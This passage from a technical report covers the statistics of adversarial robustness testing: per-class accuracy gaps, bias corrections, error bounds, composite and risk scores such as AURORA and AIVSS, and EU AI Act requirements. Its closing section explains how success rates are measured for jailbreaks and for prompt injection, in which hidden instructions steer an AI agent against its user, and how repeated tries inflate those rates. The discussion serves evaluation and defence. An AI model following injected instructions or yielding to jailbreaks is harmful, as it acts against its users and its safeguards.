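The first, third and fourth rows match the sizes of the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet test sets. The normal distribution is a good approximation to counts of images. An exact calculation for the last row gives a gap of 45 points instead of 46.

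A model tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images will tend to show a larger class gap than the same model tested on all 10,000 test images. Gaps are comparable only between tests with similar numbers of images per class, unless the evaluator corrects for the difference in sample size.

Several groups have found gaps of about 50 points on CIFAR-10, ten times what chance would produce, so the gaps are real. The bias in the minimum is small when one class is clearly the weakest, because chance then seldom changes which class scores lowest. It is larger when several classes are close. In Pethick and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the weakest class scored 23.5% and the two weakest averaged 24.0%. If both had a true accuracy of 24.0%, the lower of the two would score 23.2% on average.

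Their CIFAR-100 result is harder to interpret. If all 100 classes had the model's average accuracy of 28%, we would expect the worst to score about 17%, so a score of zero means that some classes really are much weaker than average. But a class can score zero even if its true accuracy is above zero. If ten classes each had a true accuracy of 3%, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would score zero.

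The usual 95% interval is too narrow for a class chosen because it had the lowest score. One simple fix is to widen every class's interval until all of them are likely to contain their true values at the same time. For ten classes, this means replacing the multiplier 1.96 with 2.81, which increases the margin of error for a class with 1,000 images and accuracy near 50% from 3.1 to 4.4 percentage points.

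### Bias in other measures of spread

Other measures besides the class gap have this problem. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) studied six measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups of people, including the gap, the ratio of the best score to the worst, the mean absolute deviation and the variance. The mathematics is the same for classes of images.

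For measures built from absolute differences, the proof rests on the fact that an absolute value can't be negative. If two classes are equally robust, a random error in either direction makes them look different, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. For the variance, with the sum of squares divided by K − 1, the proof gives the exact size of the bias:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

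Lum and colleagues used simulations for measures that were harder to analyse. They divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 groups, with true scores evenly spaced up to 90%, and repeated each test 1,000 times. All six measures were too high on average, and the bias grew with the number of groups. The Gini coefficient was not among the six, but it should have the same problem because its numerator is a sum of absolute differences.

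The variance formula is also the basis for a correction, which subtracts the average of the classes' estimated squared standard errors from the observed variance. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

This changes the earlier comparison of Amerehi and Healy's two ImageNet models. If each class had 50 images, as in the usual ImageNet validation set, the correction gives:

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
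|---|---|---|
| Observed standard deviation | 4.7 points | 15.8 points |
| Standard deviation from sampling alone | 3.3 points | 6.1 points |
| Corrected standard deviation | 3.3 points | 14.6 points |
| Observed standard deviation / mean accuracy | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Corrected standard deviation / mean accuracy | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Half of the variance between classes in the standard model is sampling noise. Correcting for sampling noise increases the contrast between the standard and adversarially trained models in absolute terms but removes most of it in relative terms. The apparent evidence that adversarial training reduces relative inequality between classes was therefore largely due to small classes.

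### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The *bootstrap* is a popular way to get a confidence interval for a statistic when the interval has no simple formula. The evaluator randomly draws images from the test results, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recomputes the statistic. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recomputed values give a 95% confidence interval.

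Bootstrap resampling adds sampling noise to measures of spread a second time. The original class scores already differ from the true ones by chance, and resampling adds another random error of about the same size. Suppose there are 100 classes of 50 images, all with a true accuracy of 80%. The true standard deviation between classes is zero, but the observed one is about 5.7 points, and the one in the bootstrap samples is about 8.0 points. Subtracting the sampling variance once from the variance in each bootstrap sample still leaves the estimated spread too high.

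Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both layers of noise. If a class has n images and a score of a* in a bootstrap sample, their *double-corrected* estimate subtracts the average over classes of

a*(1 − a*) × (2/n − 1/n²)

They tested the three versions on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 100 groups and about 5,000 people. A 95% interval should contain the true variance in about 95% of them. The actual shares were:

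| True scores | Group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80% | All 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| All 80% | 10 to 90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| 10% to 90% | All 50 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| 10% to 90% | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction can change the conclusion. Lum and colleagues used a census dataset to compare how often an income classifier correctly identified high earners in different racial and age groups. The uncorrected intervals for the variance between groups excluded zero, which suggested real differences, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

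### Split samples and pooled estimates

The double correction works for the variance but not for the minimum or the gap. For those, the evaluator can split the test images in two, choose the worst class using the first half, and estimate its robust accuracy using only the second. Chance errors that made a class rank last in the first half don't affect its score in the second. In the example with ten equal classes, the estimate then averages 50% rather than less. If the best class is also chosen using the first half, the gap measured on the second half averages zero in this example.

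This requires only the per-image results and no further attacks. It is less precise, because an estimate near 50% has a margin of error of 4.4 points with 500 images, compared with 3.1 points with all 1,000. Swapping the two halves and averaging the two estimates recovers some of the lost precision.

On average, the ordinary minimum is too low, while the split estimate is too high because the class selected on the first half may not be the weakest. If the selection is always correct, the split estimate is right on average. Reporting both shows roughly where the true minimum lies. With 1,000 classes of 50 images, each half has only 25 images per class, so it makes more sense to select the weakest 100 classes on one half and report their average on the other.

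A second remedy is to use data from other classes when estimating each class's score. This is most needed when groups are tiny. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 5,000 diabetes patients that included 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were also Hispanic. An evaluator would learn very little from a separate score for those six, so the paper's method fits one regression to all the groups at once, and data from groups that share an attribute, such as age, inform each other's estimates.

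The simplest form of pooling moves each class's score a towards the overall mean m:

pooled score = m + w × (a − m)

w = true variance between classes / (true variance + squared standard error)

A class with many images has a small standard error, so w is close to 1 and pooling hardly changes its score. With the corrected ImageNet figures above, w is about 0.50 for the standard model and 0.85 for the adversarially trained one. A class in which every attacked image was misclassified would get a pooled score of 3.0% for the standard model and 4.5% for the adversarially trained one, instead of zero.

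*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) combines this kind of pooling with the same model's results on other datasets. On census data from 50 US states and territories, with only a tenth of the data available, the method roughly halved the typical error compared with scoring each group separately. Evaluators of image classifiers could similarly pool CIFAR-100 classes within the dataset's 20 broader categories, or use other models' per-class results, since the same classes tend to be weak in many models.

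Pooling gives more accurate estimates for the classes as a group, but it makes the weakest classes look more robust. Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates tend to understate disparity, and they recommend also reporting confidence intervals. Where an attacker can choose the class, a split estimate is a safer basis for a claim about the worst class.

### The GF-Score's error bounds

Shah and colleagues give their class scores a formal margin of error. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value when all that is known is the range of the data, here 0 to 1.253. With probability at least 1 − δ, all K class scores are within

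√(π × ln(2K/δ) / (4n))

of their true values, where n is the number of images per class. The margin for the class gap is twice as large, because the best and worst scores can both be wrong. With δ = 5%, the formula gives:

| Classes | Images per class | Margin for each class | Margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | ±0.069 | ±0.14 |
| 10 | 50 | ±0.31 | ±0.61 |
| 1,000 | 50 | ±0.41 | ±0.82 |

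Shah and colleagues report the ±0.069 in the first row. In a chart caption, they give a margin of about 0.35 for the gap on ImageNet with 50 images per class, but by their formula, a margin that small would require about 270 images per class.

The number of test images strongly affects the sampling error, but the paper's description of them is ambiguous. It mentions the standard test sets of 10,000 and 50,000 images, but also "GAN-generated samples", following Li and colleagues' protocol, which uses 500 generated images in total. With 500 images, CIFAR-10 would have about 50 per class, and a margin of ±0.61 would exceed every CIFAR-10 gap in the paper. On ImageNet, at least half of the classes would have no images.

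The paper probably used the full test sets. It refers to 1,000 samples per class on CIFAR-10 and to computing the outputs for 50,000 ImageNet images. In all 17 CIFAR-10 rows, the plain average of the ten class scores matches the overall score, as it should with equal class sizes. Of the 17 overall scores, 15 are lower than Li and colleagues' scores for the same models. This would fit a switch from generated to real images, because AutoAttack also succeeded more often on the real ones.

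With 1,000 images per class, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.14 for the gap between a model's best and worst classes. Three CIFAR-10 models, including Wu2020, have gaps smaller than this, so the bound can't rule out that their classes are equally robust. But the inequality allows for the most variable data possible, and Wu2020's low averages limit how much its results can vary. Accounting for this limit reduces its margin to at most about 0.03, well below its observed gap of 0.111. With only 50 images per class, that margin could be as large as 0.13, and the gap could be due to chance. On ImageNet, even Hoeffding's looser bound implies a true gap of at least 0.31 for every model.

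Li and colleagues' guarantee for the overall GREAT Score is even looser. With 500 images, it gives a 95% margin of ±0.80 for a score whose maximum is 1.253, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives ±0.076. None of these bounds shows whether the score is a valid lower bound on the distance an attacker needs.

### Errors that more test images do not reduce

This kind of confidence interval accounts only for error from the choice of test images. Three other sources of error need different checks, and tests of language models have a fourth, mistakes by the judge.

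| Source of error | How to examine it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test images | Confidence interval; paired test | Images per class and margin |
| Training run | Train again with other random seeds | Mean and spread over runs |
| Random start of the attack | Repeat the attack on the same model | Worst case for each image over all starts |
| Attack too weak | Use stronger or adaptive attacks | Attacks used and the lowest figure found |

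Training involves random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed, and stopped each at about 99.4% clean accuracy. They then used a verifier to look for robustness proofs on the same 100 images. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, certified robustness averaged 54.3% across the networks, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points.

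The choice of images can't explain a spread that large, since 100 images give a standard error of only about 5 points. Le and Cao also split the images in half and found a correlation of at least 0.96 between the networks' results on the two halves. On photographs of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points and the correlation was as low as 0.31. Some of the best seeds on the Mars photographs probably scored well by chance, so picking the best seed on a test set would overstate how well the network does on new images.

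Le and Cao point out that their largest standard deviations exceed the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. That is a good reason to train several models, but their networks had ordinary training, and a missing proof of robustness doesn't mean that an attack exists. Models trained to be robust may vary much less. In *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025), five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes had robust accuracies between 22.1% and 22.5%. Their standard deviation was 0.15 points, below the standard error of 0.4 points expected from 10,000 test images.

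An average can stay stable while results for individual classes change more, because gains in one class can offset losses in another. *Fair Comparison* (2021), a study of clean accuracy, therefore computes both the standard deviation of overall accuracy over ten training runs and the average of the per-class standard deviations over the same runs. Robustness evaluators could do the same, since worst-class accuracy varied far more than average accuracy in Pethick and colleagues' three runs.

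Repeated training is essential for claims about a training method but irrelevant to claims about one finished model, such as a product under review.

Many attacks start from a random change to the image, so two runs can break different images. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, repeats its PGD and APGD attacks with five random seeds and reports the spread of results. A large spread suggests that the search for adversarial examples is incomplete. Robust accuracy should use the worst result for each input across all starts, not the average.

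A weak attack can overstate robustness by far more than any of the margins above. On RobustBench, better attacks lowered the neural ODE defence's score by 7.1 points and k-Winners-Take-All's by 11.1, although their sampling margins were only 0.9 and 0.8 points. Testing more images with the original attacks would have narrowed these margins without correcting the overestimates.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the upper end of the interval still applies to the true value. The leading model's true robust accuracy on similar images is unlikely to be above 74.6%. The lower end, 72.8%, applies only to accuracy under the same attacks on other similar images, and a better attack could reduce accuracy below it.

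## Composite scores and risk scores

An attack test can produce a dozen figures for one model, but whoever decides whether to use the model often wants just one. A *composite score* merges several robustness metrics into a single number, using only the test results. A *risk score* weights each kind of failure by how likely someone is to try to cause it and how much harm it would do, so it also needs estimates of that likelihood and harm, which an attack test doesn't supply.

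### How AURORA computes its score

AURORA, the testing tool for tabular classifiers, reports a composite score from 0 to 100. Silva and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a network intrusion detector, a set of decision trees that labels each connection as normal traffic or one of three kinds of attack. The model uses the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection as its four features. It classifies 99.3% of 1,000 clean test rows correctly.

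Protocol and state are categories. The table has one column for each possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Attacks designed for images ignore this rule. One of them, HopSkipJumpAttack, put values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. No real connection could produce such a row, so AURORA gives these successes less weight. Its *distance adjustment* works as follows:

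1. Measure the distance D between the original row and the altered one. Switching one category to another changes two columns and adds 2. Numerical features add their straight-line distance, after scaling.
2. Compute a threshold T, which is twice the number of categorical features plus the sum of the numerical features' medians. Here T is about 4.03.
3. If D is above T, increase D by a penalty for each broken rule, such as two active values for one category.
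4. Multiply the attack's success rate by a weight. The weight is 1 up to T, falls in a straight line to 0.1 at 2T, and is T / (20 × (D − 1.5T)) beyond that.

HopSkipJumpAttack changed the model's prediction on 81.8% of rows, but its adjusted rate is 0.12% because its altered rows had a typical distance of 147.22, which gives a weight of 0.0014.

The score then combines three ingredients:

score = 100 − (adjusted targeted success rate + adjusted misclassification rate + attack deterioration) / 3

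The targeted attacks are designed to make malicious connections pass as normal. The misclassification rate is the share of predictions that change, and attack deterioration is the drop in accuracy as a percentage of clean accuracy. A model is rated "not robust" if it scores 20 or less, "weakly robust" up to 40, "moderately robust" up to 60, "robust" up to 80, and "very robust" above 80.

Silva and colleagues ran each image attack in its original form and in a constrained form that repairs the altered row afterwards, so that each category has exactly one active value. They also ran A2PM, a method that uses information about the data's distribution. These are the results for A2PM and the constrained attacks, all of which stayed within the distance threshold:

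| Attack | Changed predictions, untargeted | Attack deterioration, untargeted | Malicious rows passed as normal, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 89.2% | 88.6% | 84.5% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 42.9% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Boundary Attack | 9.4% | 9.3% | 12.2% |
| Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO) | 0% | 0% | none |

The same model receives four different scores:

| Attacks used | Averaged over attacks | Worst case |
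|---|---|---|
| A2PM and constrained attacks | 65, "robust" | 13, "not robust" |
| Original attacks, ignoring the data's rules | 83, "very robust" | 73, "robust" |

The worst case uses the highest value of each component, which gives a score of 100 − (84.5 + 89.2 + 88.6) / 3, or about 13. It still uses one attack for the whole test set, and taking the worst attack for each input could give a lower score.

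The most useful figure for this detector is A2PM's 84.5% success rate at making malicious traffic pass as normal. The verdict "robust" doesn't reflect that rate or the attack's speed, which was less than a fifth of a second for the whole test.

### What an unsuccessful attack adds to the average

ZOO found no adversarial examples. It estimates gradients by making tiny changes to the input and measuring the effect on the model's confidence. A decision tree's output changes only when a value crosses one of the tree's thresholds, so the estimates are probably zero almost everywhere. If so, ZOO failed because it doesn't suit this type of model, and its result is not evidence of robustness.

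The average score nevertheless appears to count ZOO as a success for the model. The following reconstruction uses the published results for each attack. It averages the changed predictions over untargeted attacks and the attack deterioration over all attacks, which reproduces the published score:

| | ZOO counted as 0% | ZOO left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean targeted success rate | 36.3% | 48.3% |
| Mean share of changed predictions | 35.4% | 47.2% |
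| Mean attack deterioration | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| Score | 65, "robust" | 54, "moderately robust" |

Other reasonable ways of averaging give 64 to 66 with ZOO and 53 to 55 without it, so removing ZOO changes the band in every case. If the tool had included five attacks as ineffective as ZOO instead of one, the same model would have scored 83 and been rated "very robust", while its worst-case score would have stayed at 13.

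### When invalid attacks make a model look better

AURORA's score sensibly gives less weight to impossible rows, but it ends up counting them in the model's favour. An attack that breaks the rules of the data doesn't meet the threat model, so its successes shouldn't count for or against the model. When an attack produces only impossible rows, its two adjusted rates fall almost to zero. Attack deterioration isn't adjusted, but it can lower the score by at most 33.3 points. An evaluator who uses only such attacks will therefore give any model a score of at least 66 or 67, which counts as "robust".

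Silva and colleagues warn against judging the model by the score of 83, which they present as an example of how bad testing can mislead. A safer design would report that no valid attack had succeeded and give no score.

The adjustment also uses a single weight for each attack, based on a median distance. Suppose an attack succeeds on 800 of 1,000 rows, 390 times with small, valid changes and 410 times with enormous ones. The median distance is enormous, so the adjusted rate is about 0.1%, even though the attack succeeded on 39% of the rows with valid changes alone. Checking each row separately and counting only the valid successes would give the correct rate without a distance formula.

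The threshold allows changes that may not be realistic. Every category can change at once, so the threshold can't flag any switch from one valid category to another. If no category changes, the numerical features alone can change by a total of up to 4.03, although their medians add up to only about 0.03.

A row can also follow every formatting rule and still be impossible. For example, a UDP connection can't end with a TCP reset, but a row combining the two would pass the checks. Silva and colleagues list dependencies between features as future work. For an intrusion detector, the evaluator should also check whether the altered connection would still achieve the attacker's goal.

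Repairing rows after the attack weakens it, because the repair may move a row that fooled the model back to the correct side of the decision boundary. Boundary Attack's 9.4% may therefore reflect the repair more than the model. Silva and colleagues plan to enforce the rules at every step of the search, which would be a fairer test.

### Overlapping ingredients, weights and bands

AURORA weights its three components equally, but two of them, the misclassification rate and attack deterioration, are nearly equal for an accurate model because almost every changed prediction is a new error. Under untargeted A2PM, they are 89.2% and 88.6%. In effect, errors of any kind get two thirds of the weight, and classifying an attack as normal gets one third.

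This matters when models fail in different ways. Take two invented intrusion detectors:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious rows passed as normal | 0% | 40% |
| Changed predictions | 60% | 40% |
| Attack deterioration | 60% | 40% |
| Score | 60 | 60 |

Attacks on detector A only make it confuse one kind of malicious traffic with another, so it still raises an alarm every time. Detector B misses 40% of the malicious connections. Most network operators would much prefer A. The formula ranks A higher only if the targeted success rate gets more than one third of the weight. That weight depends on what the operator cares about, so the test results can't determine it.

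The limits of the bands are also arbitrary. They divide the scale into five equal parts without regard to what a score means in use. A score of 65 means that the three failure rates average 35%, and whether that is "robust" depends on whether the model filters spam or controls a medical device. A composite score can still help a developer notice a change between two versions of a model if the attacks, data and score weights stay the same, but the individual failure rates are more informative for decisions about using the model.

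### From success rates to expected cost

A risk score makes the weights explicit and gives them a meaning. For a classifier, the simplest version is

expected cost per attack = sum over classes of (probability that the attacker targets the class × attack success rate for the class × cost of an error)

Suppose a car's sign reader has two kinds of sign to deal with, and an error on a speed limit costs 1 unit:

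| Class | Targeting probability | Attack success rate | Cost of an error | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 0.05 | 0.6 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Speed limits | 0.95 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.19 |

The expected cost is 3.19 units per attack, and stop signs account for 94% of it. The overall attack success rate is 22% (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2), and most of the successful attacks are on speed limit signs.

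The repair that most reduces the overall attack success rate may not be the one that most reduces the expected cost. Halving the success rate for speed limits would lower the overall rate from 22% to 12.5% but the expected cost only from 3.19 to about 3.10. Halving the rate for stop signs would lower the overall rate only to 20.5% but cut the expected cost to 1.69.

The costs and targeting probabilities are usually rough guesses, so it helps to check how wrong they could be before the conclusion changes. Stop signs contribute more than speed limits as long as misreading one costs more than about 6.3 units. At a cost of 100, they contribute more if attackers target them at least once in about 300 attacks. The conclusion is therefore much more reliable than the figure of 3.19, which is also subject to sampling error. If the 60% comes from 100 stop signs, its 95% interval is about 50% to 69%,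 which puts the contribution between about 2.5 and 3.5.

If the attacker can choose the class, the targeting probability for stop signs becomes 1, and the expected cost rises to 0.6 × 100 = 60 units per attack, almost 19 times the earlier figure. This assumes the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. A thief or fraudster would choose the class that pays best, which may not be the one that does the most damage.

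The cost can also depend on which wrong answer the model gives. Suppose the 60% untargeted success rate for stop signs consists of 50% read as "give way", at a cost of 20, and 10% read as a high speed limit, at a cost of 500. The expected cost is still 0.5 × 20 + 0.1 × 500 = 60. But if a targeted attack can produce the high speed limit 25% of the time, its expected cost is 125, even though it succeeds less often. The untargeted success rate does not reflect this higher cost. When some errors are much worse than others, the evaluator should run targeted attacks towards the worst ones.

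### Why a success rate is not a likelihood of attack

A 60% success rate in a test does not show how often people will try the attack. With the same test result, the expected cost is about 6 units a year if there are two attempts a year and about 3,190 if there are 1,000.

A real attempt may be more or less likely to succeed than one in the test. Real attackers may know less about the model, and an adversarial sticker has to work from several distances and angles. But attackers may also find a stronger attack or have unlimited tries. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, accordingly treats the attack success rate as an estimate of vulnerability to one fixed family of attacks.

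An error also has to get past the rest of the system before it causes harm. If the car checks its sign reader's output against a map, and this catches 80% of misread stop signs, the average harm from a misread stop sign falls from 100 to 20, although the model's success rate under attack stays the same.

Targeting probabilities can also change in response to the defence. If the developer makes stop signs much harder to attack, some attackers will move to another class. A risk score that keeps the old probabilities will then overstate the improvement.

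### Multiplying ratings

Many organisations have no estimates of probability or cost, so they rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. These ratings are *ordinal*, meaning they give an order but not the distance between steps. A 4 is worse than a 2, but it isn't necessarily twice as bad.

Suppose attack A has a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 2, while attack B has a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5. The products are 6 and 5, so A looks worse. But if each step on both scales represents a doubling, the ratings 1 to 5 stand for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The products then become 8 and 16, which makes B twice as bad as A, even though the ratings are the same.

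If each step in a rating multiplies the quantity by the same factor, adding the ratings gives the correct order (5 for A and 6 for B). If the steps have no defined size, neither sums nor products are reliable. Even a rough range, such as "between 1 and 10 attempts a year", is better than a rating, because multiplying it by a cost gives a meaningful result.

### A published scoring scheme: AIVSS

The software security organisation OWASP publishes a scoring scheme, AIVSS, for security flaws in AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions through software tools. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March 2026. The scheme starts from CVSS, a widely used severity rating for software flaws that runs from 0 to 10, and raises it according to what the agent can do:

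uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

An assessor scores each of the ten factors as 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (full). They are:

- acting without human approval;
- access to external tools;
- control through natural language;
- use of information about its surroundings;
- unpredictable behaviour;
- decisions that are hard to trace;
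- memory that lasts between sessions;
- changing identities or permissions;
- interaction with other agents;
- the ability to modify itself.

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 if protection is weak or absent, 0.83 if it is partial and 0.67 if it is strong. A score is "medium" from 4.0, "high" from 7.0 and "critical" from 9.0.

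If a flaw has a CVSS score of 5.0 and a working demonstration, and the agent's factors add up to 6, the uplift is 5 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 2.91. The score is then 7.9 ("high") without protection, 6.6 ("medium") with partial protection and 5.3 with strong protection.

The uplift is useful for deciding what to repair. In an OWASP example, a flaw's score rises from 2.1 to 7.1 because of the agent's abilities. Fixing the small technical flaw alone wouldn't help much, so it makes sense to restrict the agent, for instance by removing tools or requiring human approval.

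OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal and tells users not to average them and to ignore differences within a band, such as 9.4 against 9.7. The same caution applies to the inputs. Adding the ten factors assumes that limited memory is half as dangerous as long-term memory, and that memory matters as much as autonomy. The formula weights all ten factors equally, even though OWASP's own table names autonomy, tools and language as the main factors in tool misuse.

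OWASP also treats a difference as meaningful if it crosses a band limit, such as the difference between 6.8 and 7.2. This is hard to defend because two small judgements could move a score across the limit. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0, raising two factors by half a point each adds almost 0.5 to the score.

The mitigation factor matters even more. With strong protection, the highest possible score is 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, so even an actively exploited flaw of maximum severity in a fully autonomous agent would be rated "medium". OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it with data from real deployments. Until then, the evidence that protection is "strong" deserves close attention.

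The formula has no term for a measured attack success rate. If working demonstrations exist for two flaws, both get a multiplier of 0.97, even if one attack works every time and the other once in a thousand tries. AIVSS can help a security team decide which flaws to look at first, but it doesn't estimate expected harm. OWASP is also working on a method based on decision trees, which could avoid arithmetic on ordinal ratings.

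### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices, hiring or law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy, perturbation budget or list of attacks.

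Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that "robustness" in paragraph 4 concerns unintentional errors and faults, while deliberate attacks come under "cybersecurity" in paragraph 5. Paragraph 5 names adversarial examples and requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

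The wording also differs in that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues interpret this as a slightly lower standard for attacks, because providers have less control over attackers. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the remaining risk must be acceptable.

Nolte and colleagues point out that the choice of metric can make a model look more robust. One common metric is the drop in accuracy from clean to altered inputs, where a smaller drop indicates a more robust model. Like the attack success rate, this metric can make a model with low clean accuracy look more robust than it is, because the model has less accuracy to lose.

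They also note that the law applies to whole systems, while most research tests models. They read the article as requiring each component to be assessed separately, and then the system as a whole. For the sign reader, that would include the map.

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July 2026, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including education, employment and law enforcement. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

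One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Once the Commission accepts a standard, following it creates a legal presumption that the system complies. The draft for paragraph 5, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), contains clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and acceptance criteria. It opened for comments in May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. The standard on robustness to faults is further behind, with a start date of 4 August 2026 on the project page for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

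### Setting pass marks before the test

The law sets no numerical threshold, so developers and buyers have to decide what is good enough. They should do so before the test, because afterwards it is easy to choose a metric, attack budget or threshold that the model already meets. A written plan should fix the attacks, the attack budget, the test data, the counting rule and the pass marks.

A cost limit can be used to set the minimum robust accuracy for each class. Suppose the operator of the sign reader accepts an expected cost of at most 10 units per attack, whichever class the attacker chooses. The highest acceptable error rate for a class is then 10 divided by the cost of an error. An error on a stop sign costs 100 units, so the error rate can be at most 10% and robust accuracy must be at least 90%. For speed limits, the cost limit allows any error rate, so the minimum has to be based on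 how accurate the sign reader must be to remain useful.

An invented set of marks could look like this:

| Requirement | Pass mark | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, expected mix of attacks | at least 75% | usefulness | 78%, pass |
| Robust accuracy, stop signs | at least 90% | error costs 100 | 40%, fail |
| Robust accuracy, speed limits | at least 70% | usefulness | 80%, pass |
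| Speed limits misread as stop signs under attack | at most 20% | sudden braking costs 50 | 5%, pass |

The first three results come from the earlier example and assume no errors on clean signs. The model must meet every mark, so a good average can't make up for the failure on stop signs. Without the last row, a developer could pass the stop-sign test with a model that often labels other signs as stop signs.

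The plan also needs a rule for sampling error. A cautious one is to pass a class only if the whole 95% interval is on the right side of the mark. For the 90% mark, the Wilson interval allows the following numbers of errors:

| Stop signs tested | Most errors allowed | Lowest passing score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 200 | 11 | 94.5% |
| 1,000 | 81 | 91.9% |

With only 50 signs, a model whose true robust accuracy is 95% would usually fail, so the evaluator should choose the number of images and the pass mark together.

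Setting a separate pass mark for each of many classes causes a related problem. A good model with a 97% chance of passing each of 40 independent class tests has only about a 30% chance of passing all of them. Grouping classes whose errors do similar harm, and setting individual pass marks only for the most dangerous classes, keeps the test strict for those classes without failing most good models by chance.

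If no available model meets the requirement, it is better to add protection elsewhere in the system than to relax the requirement, which would mean accepting a level of harm the operator had already judged too high. With the map that catches 80% of misread stop signs, the average harm per error falls to 20 units, so the same limit of 10 units allows an error rate of 50%. The sign reader would still fail because its error rate is 60%.

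## Attack success rates for language models

A language model answers in free text instead of choosing a label, so a person or program has to judge whether an attack succeeded. Most tests concern *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to carry out harmful requests it would normally refuse. Others concern *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes.

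Evaluators record one row per goal, usually a harmful request, and may collect many responses for each. Responses to the same prompt can differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A *judge* marks each response as a success or failure for the attacker. The judge can be a person, a list of phrases typical of refusals, a classifier, or another language model with written instructions. Evaluators group the goals by type of harm, such as fraud or hate speech, instead of by class.

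The usual attack success rate is

ASR = goals with at least one successful response / all goals

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that the attack success rate (ASR) is a share of requests, not of responses. In one of their tests, a model answered 50 requests 100 times each, and the ASR was 50%. Because a request counts as a success if any response to it succeeds, that could mean as few as 25 successes among the 5,000 responses, or as many as 2,500.

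### Two conditions for comparing rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (*conceptual coherence*), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (*measurement validity*). A medical trial would fail the first condition if it compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, however many patients took part.

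Evaluators define an attack success rate with a threat model that specifies a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack. They also need a rule for combining several attempts at one goal.

A 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one, GCG, on the same Llama 2 model. The new method collected 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 output settings, while GCG got only one. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted that response.

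If a request has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. A method that almost always fails on a single try could therefore score higher than 89% under the first rule, so the two published figures can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test in which GCG also gets 392 tries.

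### Repeated attempts

The success rate on one try doesn't determine the rate over many. Take two invented models, each tested on 100 requests:

| | One try | At least one success in 49 tries | Success on all 49 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 20 requests always succeed, 80 never do | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model B: every request succeeds on 20% of tries | 20% | over 99.9% | almost 0% |

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the rule in the last column, which measures how reliable an attack is. The middle column is usually more relevant to a model's safety, because an attacker who needs only one harmful answer can ignore the failures.

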